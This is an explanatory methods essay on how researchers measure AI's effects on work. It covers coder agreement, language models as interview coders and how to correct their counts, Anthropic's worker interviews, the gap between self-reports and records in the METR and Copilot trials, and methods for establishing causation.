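A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, anything above 0.61 is "substantial". Even so, these two coders would publish different results, because one found time savings in 30 per cent of transcripts and the other in 25 per cent. Of the 35 transcripts that at least one coder marked, both marked only 20.

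Kappa is also unstable when nearly all transcripts get the same label. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's scores with those of human experts on 60 interviews with mathematics teachers. On one theme, the scores matched in 93 per cent of transcripts, but kappa was only 0.20, which implies that chance would have produced about 91 per cent agreement. With a different procedure, the scores matched in 97 per cent, or about two more transcripts, and kappa rose to 0.49. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of yeses and noes along with kappa.

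Agreement calculated before any discussion between coders is also a better guide to how clear the codebook is than agreement calculated afterwards. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when users push back, reports that agreement between its human coders rose to 0.79 on a similar measure after one person had ruled on the disputed cases. The paper acknowledges that this largely reflects how consistent that person was.

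A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because coders who trained together may share a mistake. Liu and colleagues asked an independent education researcher to compare sets of labels without telling the researcher who or what had produced them. The human coders had agreed fairly well on the code "entire lesson planning", but the researcher endorsed it 32 per cent of the time when only a human had applied it and 56 per cent of the time when only a language model had. The human coders had probably read the code too narrowly, though another expert might have agreed with them.

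### Language models as coders

Nobody can read 80,000 interviews closely, so researchers increasingly have a language model label them. They give it the codebook, some labelled examples and a transcript, and ask which codes apply and which passages support each code.

To validate the labels, people have to label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's answers. Researchers can use part of this sample to improve the instructions, but they should set the rest aside until the instructions are final, because the instructions may work less well on new transcripts. Tang and colleagues used 12 of their 72 interviews for development and the other 60 for the test. Their instructions reached a kappa above 0.61 on the five interviews they used for trial runs, but only 0.49 on the 60 test interviews. Kappa on the test interviews rose to 0.60 when they told the model to reason through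 the evidence in four steps, and to 0.61 when they also took the majority verdict of ten runs. Even then, the model got all four themes right in fewer than half of the interviews. They used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* describes a larger check, on short survey answers. People labelled 1,200 answers, and GPT-4o eventually matched 89 per cent of their labels. But Pew had repeatedly rewritten the instructions after examining the model's mistakes on those same answers, so the figure is probably a little high. After people had finished labelling, Pew also added a category for answers that an AI had probably written, so the 89 per cent doesn't measure how well the model recognised them.

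Models benefit from a good codebook, as people do. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, six models labelled the same 198 conversations under two sets of rules. Their agreement with the author's labels (kappa) was 0.68 to 0.81 with rules the author had written before developing the codebook, and 0.84 to 0.91 with the codebook.

Liu and colleagues ran the hardest of these tests, with 72 codes and five models. On average, a model's labels for a message overlapped with a human's by 30 per cent, compared with 52 per cent between two humans. But when an independent expert chose between a human's labels and a model's, the expert preferred the human's 51.5 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The choice of model mattered more, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 59 per cent of its comparisons with humans and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37 per cent. The models did worst on 15 codes that required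 them to infer a teacher's purpose from context. In interviews about work, "checks the output carefully" could be such a code, because people seldom describe their own checking as careless.

Labelling mistakes do the most damage when they depend on who is speaking. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had language models label interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews. The language models applied most codes too often, and for many codes their errors varied with characteristics such as the speaker's refugee status, sex or education. A researcher using ChatGPT's labels could have concluded that parents had lower educational ambitions for sons, but the sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this.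 Small statistical models trained on the sociologists' labels were more accurate, and their errors varied with the speaker's characteristics for only one of 19 codes.

Those models date from 2023 and their error rates are now only of historical interest, but the same problem can still arise. Suppose 30 per cent of programmers and 30 per cent of nurses describe saving time, and a model wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other transcripts in both groups. If it recognises 90 per cent of the programmers' descriptions but only 60 per cent of the nurses', because nurses word them differently, the measured rates will be 34 per cent for programmers and 25 per cent for nurses. To detect this difference in accuracy, researchers need enough hand-labelled transcripts from each profession.

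### Correcting the count

If researchers know how often a model errs, they can correct its totals. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with a theme that the model flags, and specificity is the share of transcripts without it that the model leaves alone. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent flags 20 per cent of transcripts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

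true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14

So the true share is about 14 per cent. In 1,000 transcripts, about 143 have the theme, and the model flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 that don't have it, so 43 per cent of the 200 flagged transcripts are false alarms.

Researchers can also correct the total without estimating either error rate, by comparing the model's labels with people's on a random sample of, say, 200 transcripts. If the model flags 40 and people flag 29, the model's rate is 5.5 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from its total of 20 per cent gives 14.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With 200 hand-labelled transcripts and 1,000 more that only the model has labelled, their formulas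 give margins of error of about 7 points for Rogan–Gladen and 5 for the subtraction. But the 200 human labels alone would also give a margin of about 5 points. Giving the model's labels less weight in the subtraction reduces the margin to 4. With a classifier this poor, the 1,000 extra transcripts do little to make a single overall percentage more precise.

False alarms are especially troublesome for rare themes, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows for harmful material online. If 1 per cent of accountants had lost their jobs to AI, the model in the example would flag nearly 11 per cent, almost all of them wrongly. The correction works only if the error rates are right for the transcripts being studied. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, and acknowledges assuming that the error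 rates are the same for comparisons that were not checked by hand.

The correction also brings the count closer to human judgement, which may vary between annotators. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied it to Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. A model had classed 23.3 per cent of them as educational, and the correction reduced this to 19.5 per cent. Relying on only one of the two annotators would have given 12.7 per cent, and relying on only the other would have given 24.0 per cent.

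### What Anthropic did with 80,508 interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to its AI interviewer, and 80,508 people did so within a week. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It then asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values.

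In April, Anthropic published a second analysis of the interviews, about productivity and fear of losing work. The interviewer hadn't asked directly about much of what this analysis needed, so Claude inferred it. Claude worked out people's occupations from passing remarks about their jobs, and could tell the career stage of about half of them.

Claude also rated each person's gain in productivity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant "less productive", 2 meant "no change", and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. Someone who had finished four hours' work in two hours scored 5, and someone who had built a website in days instead of months scored 7. The average was 5.1, or "substantially more productive". On an ordinary seven-point scale, with "no change" at 4, the same number would suggest only a slight gain. Anthropic used an ordinary scale for speed in the same analysis, so readers can't compare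 the two scores directly.

Of those who mentioned effects on productivity, 48 per cent cited scope, the ability to do new kinds of work, and 40 per cent cited speed. Workers in the best- and worst-paid occupations described the largest gains. A fifth of all respondents voiced concern about economic displacement. People were more likely to see a threat to their own role if Claude was used for a large share of the tasks in their occupation. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the proportion who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. Early-career workers were much more worried than senior ones.

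The last result may be partly an artefact. Someone who says that nobody hires juniors any more gives Claude a reason to classify them both as worried and as early in their career. An equally junior person who isn't worried may never mention their career stage, and would then be left out of the comparison. Asking everyone how long they had worked would have solved this. The link with occupation is more convincing because the figures for Claude use come from separate data. Even so, people who talk about their jobs at length are more likely both to reveal an occupation and to mention a threat to it.

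The finding that a fifth of people voiced concern depends on how accurately Claude recognises concern. If its error rates were those in the worked example, the true share would be 14 per cent, though the error rates may well be much lower. In an earlier study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic reported that the model and human raters agreed in 84 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the category. But if a fifth of people raise a theme, a model that never flagged it would still agree with human raters 80 per cent of the time, so readers need the sensitivity and specificity for each code.

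Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, object that the study collected qualitative data without doing qualitative research. In their view, researchers interpret interviews through their own lives and should examine and disclose how this affects their findings, which a model can't do. This is a good argument against relying on Claude to explain what losing a profession means to a translator, but a weaker one against having it count how many people mention job loss, where a clear codebook and tested error rates matter more than the coder's background.

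### Mentioned, experienced and left unsaid

The percentages in the April analysis are shares of different groups, so the last column converts them to shares of everyone interviewed. The conversion assumes that the people who "mentioned productivity" were the 58 per cent who gave a clear sign of a productivity effect, though Anthropic doesn't state this explicitly.

| Result | Published share | Share of whom | Approximate share of everyone |
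|---|---|---|---|
| No clear sign on productivity | 42% | Everyone | 42% |
| Named scope | 48% | People who mentioned productivity | 28% |
| Named speed | 40% | People who mentioned productivity | 23% |
| Said employers or clients got more work | 10% | The quarter who named a beneficiary | 2.5% |
| Voiced concern about displacement | A fifth | Everyone | 20% |

Roughly 55 per cent of respondents described a gain in productivity, about 3 per cent described no change or a loss, and the other 42 per cent didn't mention it. The true share who gained could be anywhere from 55 per cent, if nobody in that last group did, to 97 per cent, if all of them did. The interviews can't narrow that range, because a person who spent the conversation talking about her hope of a cure for her daughter had no reason to mention how fast she writes reports.

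Asking people about something directly gives very different numbers from counting how many mention it. In Anthropic's earlier test with 1,250 professionals, 86 per cent of the general group said in a survey that AI saved them time. In the 80,508 interviews, half of the respondents mentioned saving time. These were different people, so the gap has more than one cause, but much of it probably arises because the second group did not have to say whether AI saved them time.

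Some people who mention an effect haven't experienced it. Fifty per cent of respondents mentioned saving time, made up of 37 per cent who described it from experience and 13 per cent who expected it. Only 4 per cent had seen economic displacement, while 14 per cent expected it. "Seen" includes watching it happen to somebody else, so the 4 per cent isn't a count of people who lost work.

That 18 per cent comes from the same interviews as the "fifth" in the April analysis, and the March report has a third figure, 22.3 per cent, for a broader code called "jobs and economy". The figure for concern about unreliable AI varies even more, from 27 per cent when Anthropic counts answers to the question about worries to 37 per cent when it counts any substantial mention in the interview. Since none of these figures is wrong, a journalist could choose whichever suits the headline.

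Journalists can also change what a code means. The Decoder's *Claude survey* reported that 48 per cent had named new capabilities as the *biggest* benefit. Anthropic had counted how many people cited new capabilities as a benefit, but no one had ranked the benefits.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by having the interviewer ask everyone the few questions whose answers they intend to count, and by recording "yes", "no" and "not discussed" separately. For each yes, they should also record whether the person described something that had happened or something they expected to happen.

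### Reading selected quotations

*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) divided 343 interviews from 14 research projects into 16,940 excerpts, most of them a question with its answer. A report that quoted twenty of them would show readers about one in 850, so the quotations' value as evidence would depend on how they were chosen.

Authors tend to choose vivid quotations. In Anthropic's March report, a software engineer reports cutting a 173-day process to three days, which is memorable because it is unusual. Emotional support accounts for 6 per cent of what people said AI had done for them, but some of the longest and most moving passages are about it, including one from a soldier in Ukraine. Anthropic says these answers were among the most affecting it encountered, which is a fair reason to print them, but a reader who remembers the stories will overestimate how common they are.

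The layout and choice of quotations can also mislead readers about how common a view is. Anthropic's report on the 1,250 professionals printed equal numbers of pessimistic and optimistic quotations side by side, although most topics had a positive tone. In the larger study, which had 80,508 transcripts, Claude helped pick the quotations and was told to find representative ones. A model can find a good example of almost any theme in that many transcripts, so a fitting quotation is very weak evidence that the theme is common.

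A quotation is good evidence of what can happen and how the worker understands it. An accountant in the April analysis had built a tool that let them finish a financing task in 15 minutes instead of two hours. This shows that an accountant can build such a tool, but not how often the task comes up, how long the tool took to build or who checks the result. Readers can interpret a quotation better if they see the question that prompted it and the sentences around it, as they can for the 1,250 interviews because Anthropic released the transcripts. Researchers who can't release their transcripts could print five excerpts drawn at random from each important code, next to the ones they chose themselves.

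## Checking what workers say against records and tests

A transcript contains only what workers said, however carefully researchers label it. When an accountant says AI saves her an hour on the monthly close, she is reporting how long the work took and guessing how long it would have taken without the tool. Researchers can check the reported time against time sheets, usage logs or a diary that she fills in the same day. To check the guess, they need similar work that people did without AI, and some of the largest errors have turned up in these guesses.

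### How accurately people estimate their own use

Studies of phone and social media use give an idea of how much error to expect, because the devices can record the time people really spend. Parry and others (2021) did a meta-analysis of many such studies. Fewer than 10 per cent of people's estimates came within 5 per cent of the logged time, according to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*. At that rate, if 100 accountants had each used an AI tool for 120 minutes last week, fewer than ten would estimate between 114 and 126 minutes.

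Researchers can't correct such answers by subtracting a fixed percentage. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* notes that about as many studies found that people under-reported their use as found that they over-reported it.

A group's average can be much more accurate than its members' individual answers, because individual errors partly cancel out. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app tracked the phones of 495 adolescents and recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. When asked after the tracking period, the adolescents gave estimates that averaged 1.63 hours. Their estimates for the past year averaged 1.44 hours. This is another reason to ask the accountant about last week's close.

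### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The best-known test of what workers say about AI is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

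Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens, and they noted how long each task took, including any changes after a colleague's review. They defined the tasks before the random assignment, so splitting the same work into more pieces with AI couldn't improve the result.

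The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards estimated that the cut had been 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

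The 19 per cent takes into account how hard each task was. Becker and colleagues estimated

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect on time is e^β − 1, so 19 per cent corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Without this adjustment, the AI tasks took 34 per cent longer, but by the developers' own forecasts they were slightly harder to begin with.

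The result is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. The models tested are several generations old, and METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026. Becker and colleagues also warned at the time against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their projects unusually well.

The trial still shows how wrong a confident self-report can be. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the developers were 2 per cent slower while believing they had been 20 per cent faster, an error of 22 percentage points. At the central estimate, the error is 39 points.

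The developers apparently knew how long their tasks had taken. For a subset of tasks, Becker and colleagues recalculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings and got 25 per cent, compared with 24 per cent from the developers' own notes. (In a related analysis, they dropped tasks for which the two times differed by more than a fifth. If they did the same here, that would explain some of the agreement.) The developers' error was therefore mostly in judging how long the tasks would have taken without AI. A developer who spent 71 minutes on a task with AI and believed it had saved 20 per cent of the time must have thought the task would have taken 89 minutes without it, whereas the trial's estimate implies 60.

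It is less clear what misled them. In the recordings, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Perhaps they noticed the typing they avoided more than the minutes they spent waiting. Some may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One developer said it "felt like less effort", and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial.

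People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to program a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 55.8 per cent faster. They apparently didn't realise how much it had helped, since *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that participants in a controlled Copilot experiment underestimated their gain. Subtracting METR's 39 points from every survey result would therefore be a mistake.

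### Program changes at a Norwegian agency

In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) compared developers' opinions with records their employer already kept. The employer was the technology division of NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, where 100 developers volunteered for a Copilot licence in September 2023. The researchers interviewed 13 developers that autumn and ran a survey the following spring. They also asked permission to link the survey answers to each person's commits, the sets of changes a developer saves to a project.

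Excluding duplicates, extreme values and people who averaged less than one commit a week, the data covered 26,317 commits by 39 developers over two years. Of these developers, 25 used Copilot and 14 did not.

| Average lines of code per week | Year before Copilot | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot users: added | 188 | 200 |
| Copilot users: removed | 105 | 98 |
| Non-users: added | 80 | 70 |
| Non-users: removed | 40 | 30 |

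A researcher who had only the second year's figures would find that Copilot users added nearly three times as much code as non-users. But they had already added more than twice as much before Copilot arrived, so most of the gap reflects who volunteered. The changes among Copilot users after its introduction were not statistically significant. (Stray and colleagues put the users' rise in net lines at 16 a week, while the averages in the table imply 19. They trimmed extreme values separately for each measure, which may explain the difference.)

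Stray and colleagues see a gap between measurable output and personal experience. None of the 25 users reported a fall in productivity, although many made fewer commits than before. The rank correlation between users' reported change in productivity and the change in their weekly commits was only 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

That conclusion may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With 25 people, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.5, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The developers answered in March and April 2024, but the commits run until the start of September, so about five of the twelve months "after Copilot" came after they answered. The researchers also counted commits only in NAV's public projects.

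Some of what the developers described in interviews may not have shown up in the commits. One said he now got a solution to try sooner and rarely struggled all day with something that might lead nowhere. Avoiding such a day may not produce extra commits. Another thought that understanding the task and working with colleagues mattered more than the tool, and neither leaves much trace in the project's files.

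Microsoft found a similar mismatch in a three-week randomised trial in which engineers kept diaries. The trial enrolled more than 200 engineers, according to DX's newsletter. *How do AI coding tools actually change developer work?*, RDEL's summary of the trial, reports that 84 per cent said Copilot had improved how they worked, but that the automatic records showed no measurable gain in productivity. Three weeks may have been too short for a small gain to stand out from normal variation.

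### Minutes, diaries and timed tasks in the UK government

Office workers don't produce commits, so researchers often ask them to estimate the minutes they save. The UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 government employees Microsoft 365 Copilot for the last three months of 2024. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which it equates to 13 days a year.

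The 26-minute figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. Users chose a range for their average daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. It mentions in the results that the savings are self-reported, but its summary presents them as fact.

Counting the highest range as 60 minutes understates the savings of anyone who gained two hours. But the published options didn't let respondents report that Copilot had slowed them down, so the average could not fall below zero. The survey also under-represented people who had stopped using Copilot or never started. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used it, while Microsoft's records showed that about 20 per cent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those 20 per cent saved nothing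 and the rest saved as much as the users in the survey, the average falls to 21 minutes.

According to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions ran a six-month trial with 3,549 staff. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, Arzilli, Lynch and Page found a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

The Department for Business and Trade, which also took part in the cross-government trial, went further in checking its users' answers. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that the department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they estimated it would have taken without it, whether they had used the output, and whether they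 would have done the task without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks. It also interviewed 13 users and 6 colleagues without Copilot, and watched 11 other people do set tasks.

When someone hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the time spent as a loss. This rule cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Multiplying the department's averages by the number of diary entries gives a saving of about 56 minutes per person per working day without the rule, and about 25 minutes with it.

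The rule can undervalue new tasks, because an image that nobody would otherwise have made may still be useful. But without it, the department would have counted hours as saved that nobody would have spent. The 25 minutes are close to the 26 minutes from the larger trial, though both depend on people's guesses about working without Copilot.

To check those guesses, the department timed people doing the same tasks with and without Copilot. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the work from 1 to 5. The table shows the diary savings in minutes, before and after the adjustment, and the timed results rounded to the nearest minute.

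| Task | Saving in diaries, before / after adjustment | Timed with Copilot | Timed without | Accuracy with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 120 / 36 | 25 | 21 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Slides | 48 / 0 | 11 | 19 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Summarising reports | 96 / 48 | 13 | 42 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 / 12 | 8 | 8 | 4.3 / 4 |

The department compares the test timings with the adjusted diary savings, and so says that the two conflict on both data analysis and slides. The unadjusted savings are the fairer comparison for a set task, since everybody had to do the task and hand in a result. Using those, people made slides faster with Copilot in both the diaries and the test, and the only clear contradiction is on data analysis. The test also showed that the faster slides were much less accurate, which the diary savings could not show.

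Each group had only two or three people, so one slow reader could account for the 29 minutes saved on summaries. The department acknowledges that the sample was very small, but its evidence is too weak to support its conclusion that bias had little effect on the diary results.

In interviews, some users said they spent the time saved on work they considered more valuable, while others used it for training sessions or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed users becoming more productive. The department found no robust evidence that the savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this.

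### Interviews compared with chat logs

Anthropic compared its interviews with 1,250 professionals with an earlier analysis of Claude conversations. In the interviews, 65 per cent described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 per cent as automation. In the logs, 47 per cent of tasks involved augmentation and 49 per cent automation, and the rest were unclassified. Anthropic offers five possible explanations:

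- The interviewees may have differed from the Claude users in the logs.
- People may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so that a conversation looks more automated than the work really was.
- They may use other companies' AI for other kinds of tasks.
- The way they say they use AI may differ from the way they do.
- They may experience their work with AI as more collaborative than their conversations suggest.

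The interviewees could be right about their own work under any of the first three. Anthropic also measured shares of people in the interviews but shares of tasks in the logs. Suppose 65 people mainly use AI for augmentation and have 10 conversations each, 70 per cent of them augmentation. Another 35 mainly use it for automation and have 15 conversations each, 20 per cent of them augmentation. All 100 describe themselves correctly, yet only 48 per cent of the conversations are augmentation.

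Definitions can also make workers' accounts differ from the records. Anthropic classes a conversation as automation if the user gives an instruction such as "translate this document", or if the user keeps asking for changes, such as making an email more casual. An accountant who had Claude revise her commentary four times might well say they wrote it together.

Anthropic could rule out differences between the two samples by looking at the same people's answers and conversations. It did this in 2026, when it linked the answers of the roughly 9,700 respondents to its Economic Index Survey with a random sample of their sessions in chat, the Cowork app and the programming tool Claude Code.

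Eighty-six per cent of respondents reported working faster, 82 per cent said AI had widened the scope of their work, and 69 per cent said it had improved the quality. Sixty-eight per cent said they learned more with AI, and 57 per cent felt it had made their skills more valuable. The logs can't confirm any of this because they don't show how people would have worked without Claude, but researchers can use them to check whether people who use Claude differently also answer differently.

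People with a high share of automated sessions, in which they hand over whole tasks, reported learning about as much as everyone else. They were also more likely to say that their skills had gained value. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode without people noticing.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic looked at only 5 to 20 sessions per person. If half of someone's sessions are automated, an estimate from 20 random sessions has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and an estimate from five has one of about 44. This noise makes real relationships look weaker than they are. Anthropic still found the link with the value of skills, so it would probably also have found a similarly strong link with learning.

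Anthropic also asked workers what share of their tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. It compared the answers with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks for which it sees people using Claude. Workers in occupations with higher observed exposure also reported higher shares, which suggests that the answers are informative. But the reported shares were consistently higher than the observed ones. Anthropic suggests this is because nobody does every task in an occupation and because the survey mostly reaches heavier users.

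Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for", but this goes beyond the question it asked. An accountant may believe that AI could match her bank entries but still do it herself because her employer won't let the tool access the ledger. Her answer would raise reported exposure even though she doesn't use AI for the task. To compare reported with actual use, Anthropic would have to ask her which tasks she gave to AI last week and look for those tasks in her sessions.

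### When the record is wrong

When a worker's account and a record disagree, the record may be incomplete. In an early study of Facebook use, students reported an average of 145 minutes a day, while software on their computers logged 26. But as *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* points out, the software didn't track their phones, so some of the two-hour difference may have been real use. AI logs have the same gap. An accountant who drafts text in Claude but checks spreadsheets with Copilot will look like a light user in either company's records.

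Logs can also misrepresent working time. If an AI agent spends an hour matching bank entries while the accountant answers emails, its log shows an hour of activity, though she may have spent only two minutes giving the instruction. Commits record only the changes a developer saved, so they leave out much of his working time, including the thinking before those changes and the hours he spent reviewing a colleague's work.

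Some records aren't detailed enough to check what individual workers say. The Department for Business and Trade couldn't compare anyone's diary with that person's actions because Microsoft's dashboard provided no data on individual users. The department could calculate only that licence holders took an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, or 5.7 a week. The diaries list almost five tasks per person for the week, and one task can require several actions. The people who returned diaries were therefore probably heavier users than average, which would make their savings a poor guide to everyone else's.

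Before deciding which source is wrong, researchers should check that both cover the same people, dates and tasks. They can then ask the worker about any difference. If an accountant says AI saves her three hours a month but her time sheets record two, an interviewer can show her the sheets and ask about the third hour. She may realise she was remembering an unusually good month. Or she may explain that she fills in the sheets from memory every Friday, in which case the researcher has been comparing one self-report with another.

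## Working out whether AI caused the change

Suppose the accountant's time sheets correctly show that her monthly close takes two hours less than it did a year ago. The AI tool may have saved those hours, but so may other changes during that year.

| Rival explanation | How it could shorten the close | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Another department now chases the missing invoices | Ask who does each task she no longer does |
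| Staff cuts | With fewer colleagues, she skips checks she used to make | Compare this year's file with last year's, step by step |
| Weak hiring | She has no junior to train | Staff lists, and posts the firm left empty |
| Other software | A bank feed delivers entries ready for matching | The date on which each system arrived |
| Growing experience | She has done twelve more closes | Whether she was getting faster before the tool came |
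| Work that was already changing | She moved to simpler accounts, and took up AI because it suited them | Which came first, the new accounts or the tool |

The last explanation is the easiest to miss in an interview. The accountant will truthfully say that she started using AI and that her close got shorter, even though the change in her work led her to use AI. The same can happen to a whole firm. If management buys an AI tool because it plans to shrink the finance department, the tool and the staff cuts come at the same time, and employees may remember them as one event.

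The effect of an AI tool can also depend on other changes in the office. Suppose a bank feed alone saves 40 minutes, the AI tool alone saves nothing because it can only match entries that the feed delivers, and the two together save 120 minutes. The tool then saves 80 minutes in an office that has the feed and none in an office that doesn't, so researchers need to say which kind of office their estimate applies to.

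### Computers, pencils and pay

Economists argued for years about a similar problem when computers spread through offices. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1991; journal version 1993) used a US government survey that asked workers in 1984 and 1989 whether they used a computer at work. In 1989, computer users earned 38 per cent more per hour than other workers. The gap shrank to 21 per cent after he adjusted for education, experience, sex, union membership and similar factors. It fell to 14 per cent when he also compared people within the same detailed occupation, and to 11 per cent within the same occupation and industry.

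A pay gap that shrinks each time a researcher controls for another characteristic might shrink further with characteristics that nobody measured. Krueger himself worried that employers might give computers first to able workers who would have earned more anyway. But he argued that if the ablest had got them first, the newcomers should have pulled the average gap down as the share of workers using computers grew from 25 to 37 per cent in five years. The gap grew slightly instead, and he tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15 per cent.

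John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke answered him in 1997 using three German surveys that had also asked about other tools. They found a similar wage gap for computers, and also large gaps for people who used calculators, telephones or pencils at work, and for people who worked sitting down. Giving a worker a pencil would not plausibly raise their wages. The pencil gap appeared because people in better-paid jobs are more likely to use pencils, and the statistical comparison had not removed the other differences between those jobs and the rest.

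The pencil result shows that this kind of comparison can produce a large effect for a tool that can't have had one, so it is poor evidence about any tool's effect. It doesn't prove that computers left pay unchanged. *Computers and the Wage Structure* adds that Krueger's estimate would mean the average user needed training equivalent to two years of schooling to use a computer at work, which seems unlikely.

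Researchers can help check whether AI caused a reported change by also asking about something that can't have changed the work much, such as a second monitor. If accountants with a second monitor report as much time saved over the past year as accountants with an AI tool, the reported savings probably reflect what kind of accountant gets new equipment rather than the effect of the AI tool.

### Following the steps within one case

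A researcher with only one office to study can still check whether each step between the tool and the change took place, which political scientists call process tracing. The claim that AI made the accountant lose touch with the department heads, for example, requires that the tool gave her reasons for budget differences, that she accepted them without phoning, and that the department heads stopped telling her things they used to mention on the phone. The researcher can check the first step in the tool's log, the second in her phone records, and the third by interviewing a department head. If her calls had already declined before the office began using the tool, the claim fails.

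An explanation with several steps is right only if every step holds, so it can be improbable even when each step is likely. If a researcher is 80 per cent sure of each of three steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, she should be only about 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The most useful evidence is what one explanation predicts and the others don't. Suppose the accountant also moved to another building that spring, and the researcher thinks the move and the tool are equally likely causes. The researcher then finds that the calls stopped only for the accounts the tool covers. She estimates the chance of this finding at 90 per cent if AI was the cause and 30 per cent if the move was. The odds that AI was the cause rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. The percentages she started with are judgements, but writing them down lets readers disagree with a particular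 one.

Workers' own causal accounts are a good starting point, especially if the interviewer didn't prompt them, as in the Qualitative Impact Protocol. But tracing can only establish that AI contributed to a change in one office. It doesn't measure the effect in minutes, and it can't show whether the same thing happened elsewhere.

Interviews conducted before the tool arrives provide a baseline. The researcher should also use them to ask what else is due to change that year, such as a planned hiring freeze, because workers can easily forget such changes by December. Two rounds of earlier interviews are much better than one because they show whether the work was already changing. Suppose an accountant's time to close the books fell from 11 hours to 9 in the year before the tool and from 9 to 7 in the year after it. The accountant may simply have kept improving at the same rate, but a researcher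 with only the second pair of figures would credit AI with saving two hours.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

People who went through the same year without the tool can show what other causes did. Suppose a firm's AI users spent 10 hours a week on paperwork before the tool and 7 afterwards, while colleagues who didn't take it up went from 10 to 8.5. The colleagues' drop suggests that other causes account for about 1.5 of the 3 hours the users saved.

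| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 hours | 7 hours | −3 hours |
| Non-adopters | 10 hours | 8.5 hours | −1.5 hours |
| Difference | 0 | −1.5 hours | −1.5 hours |

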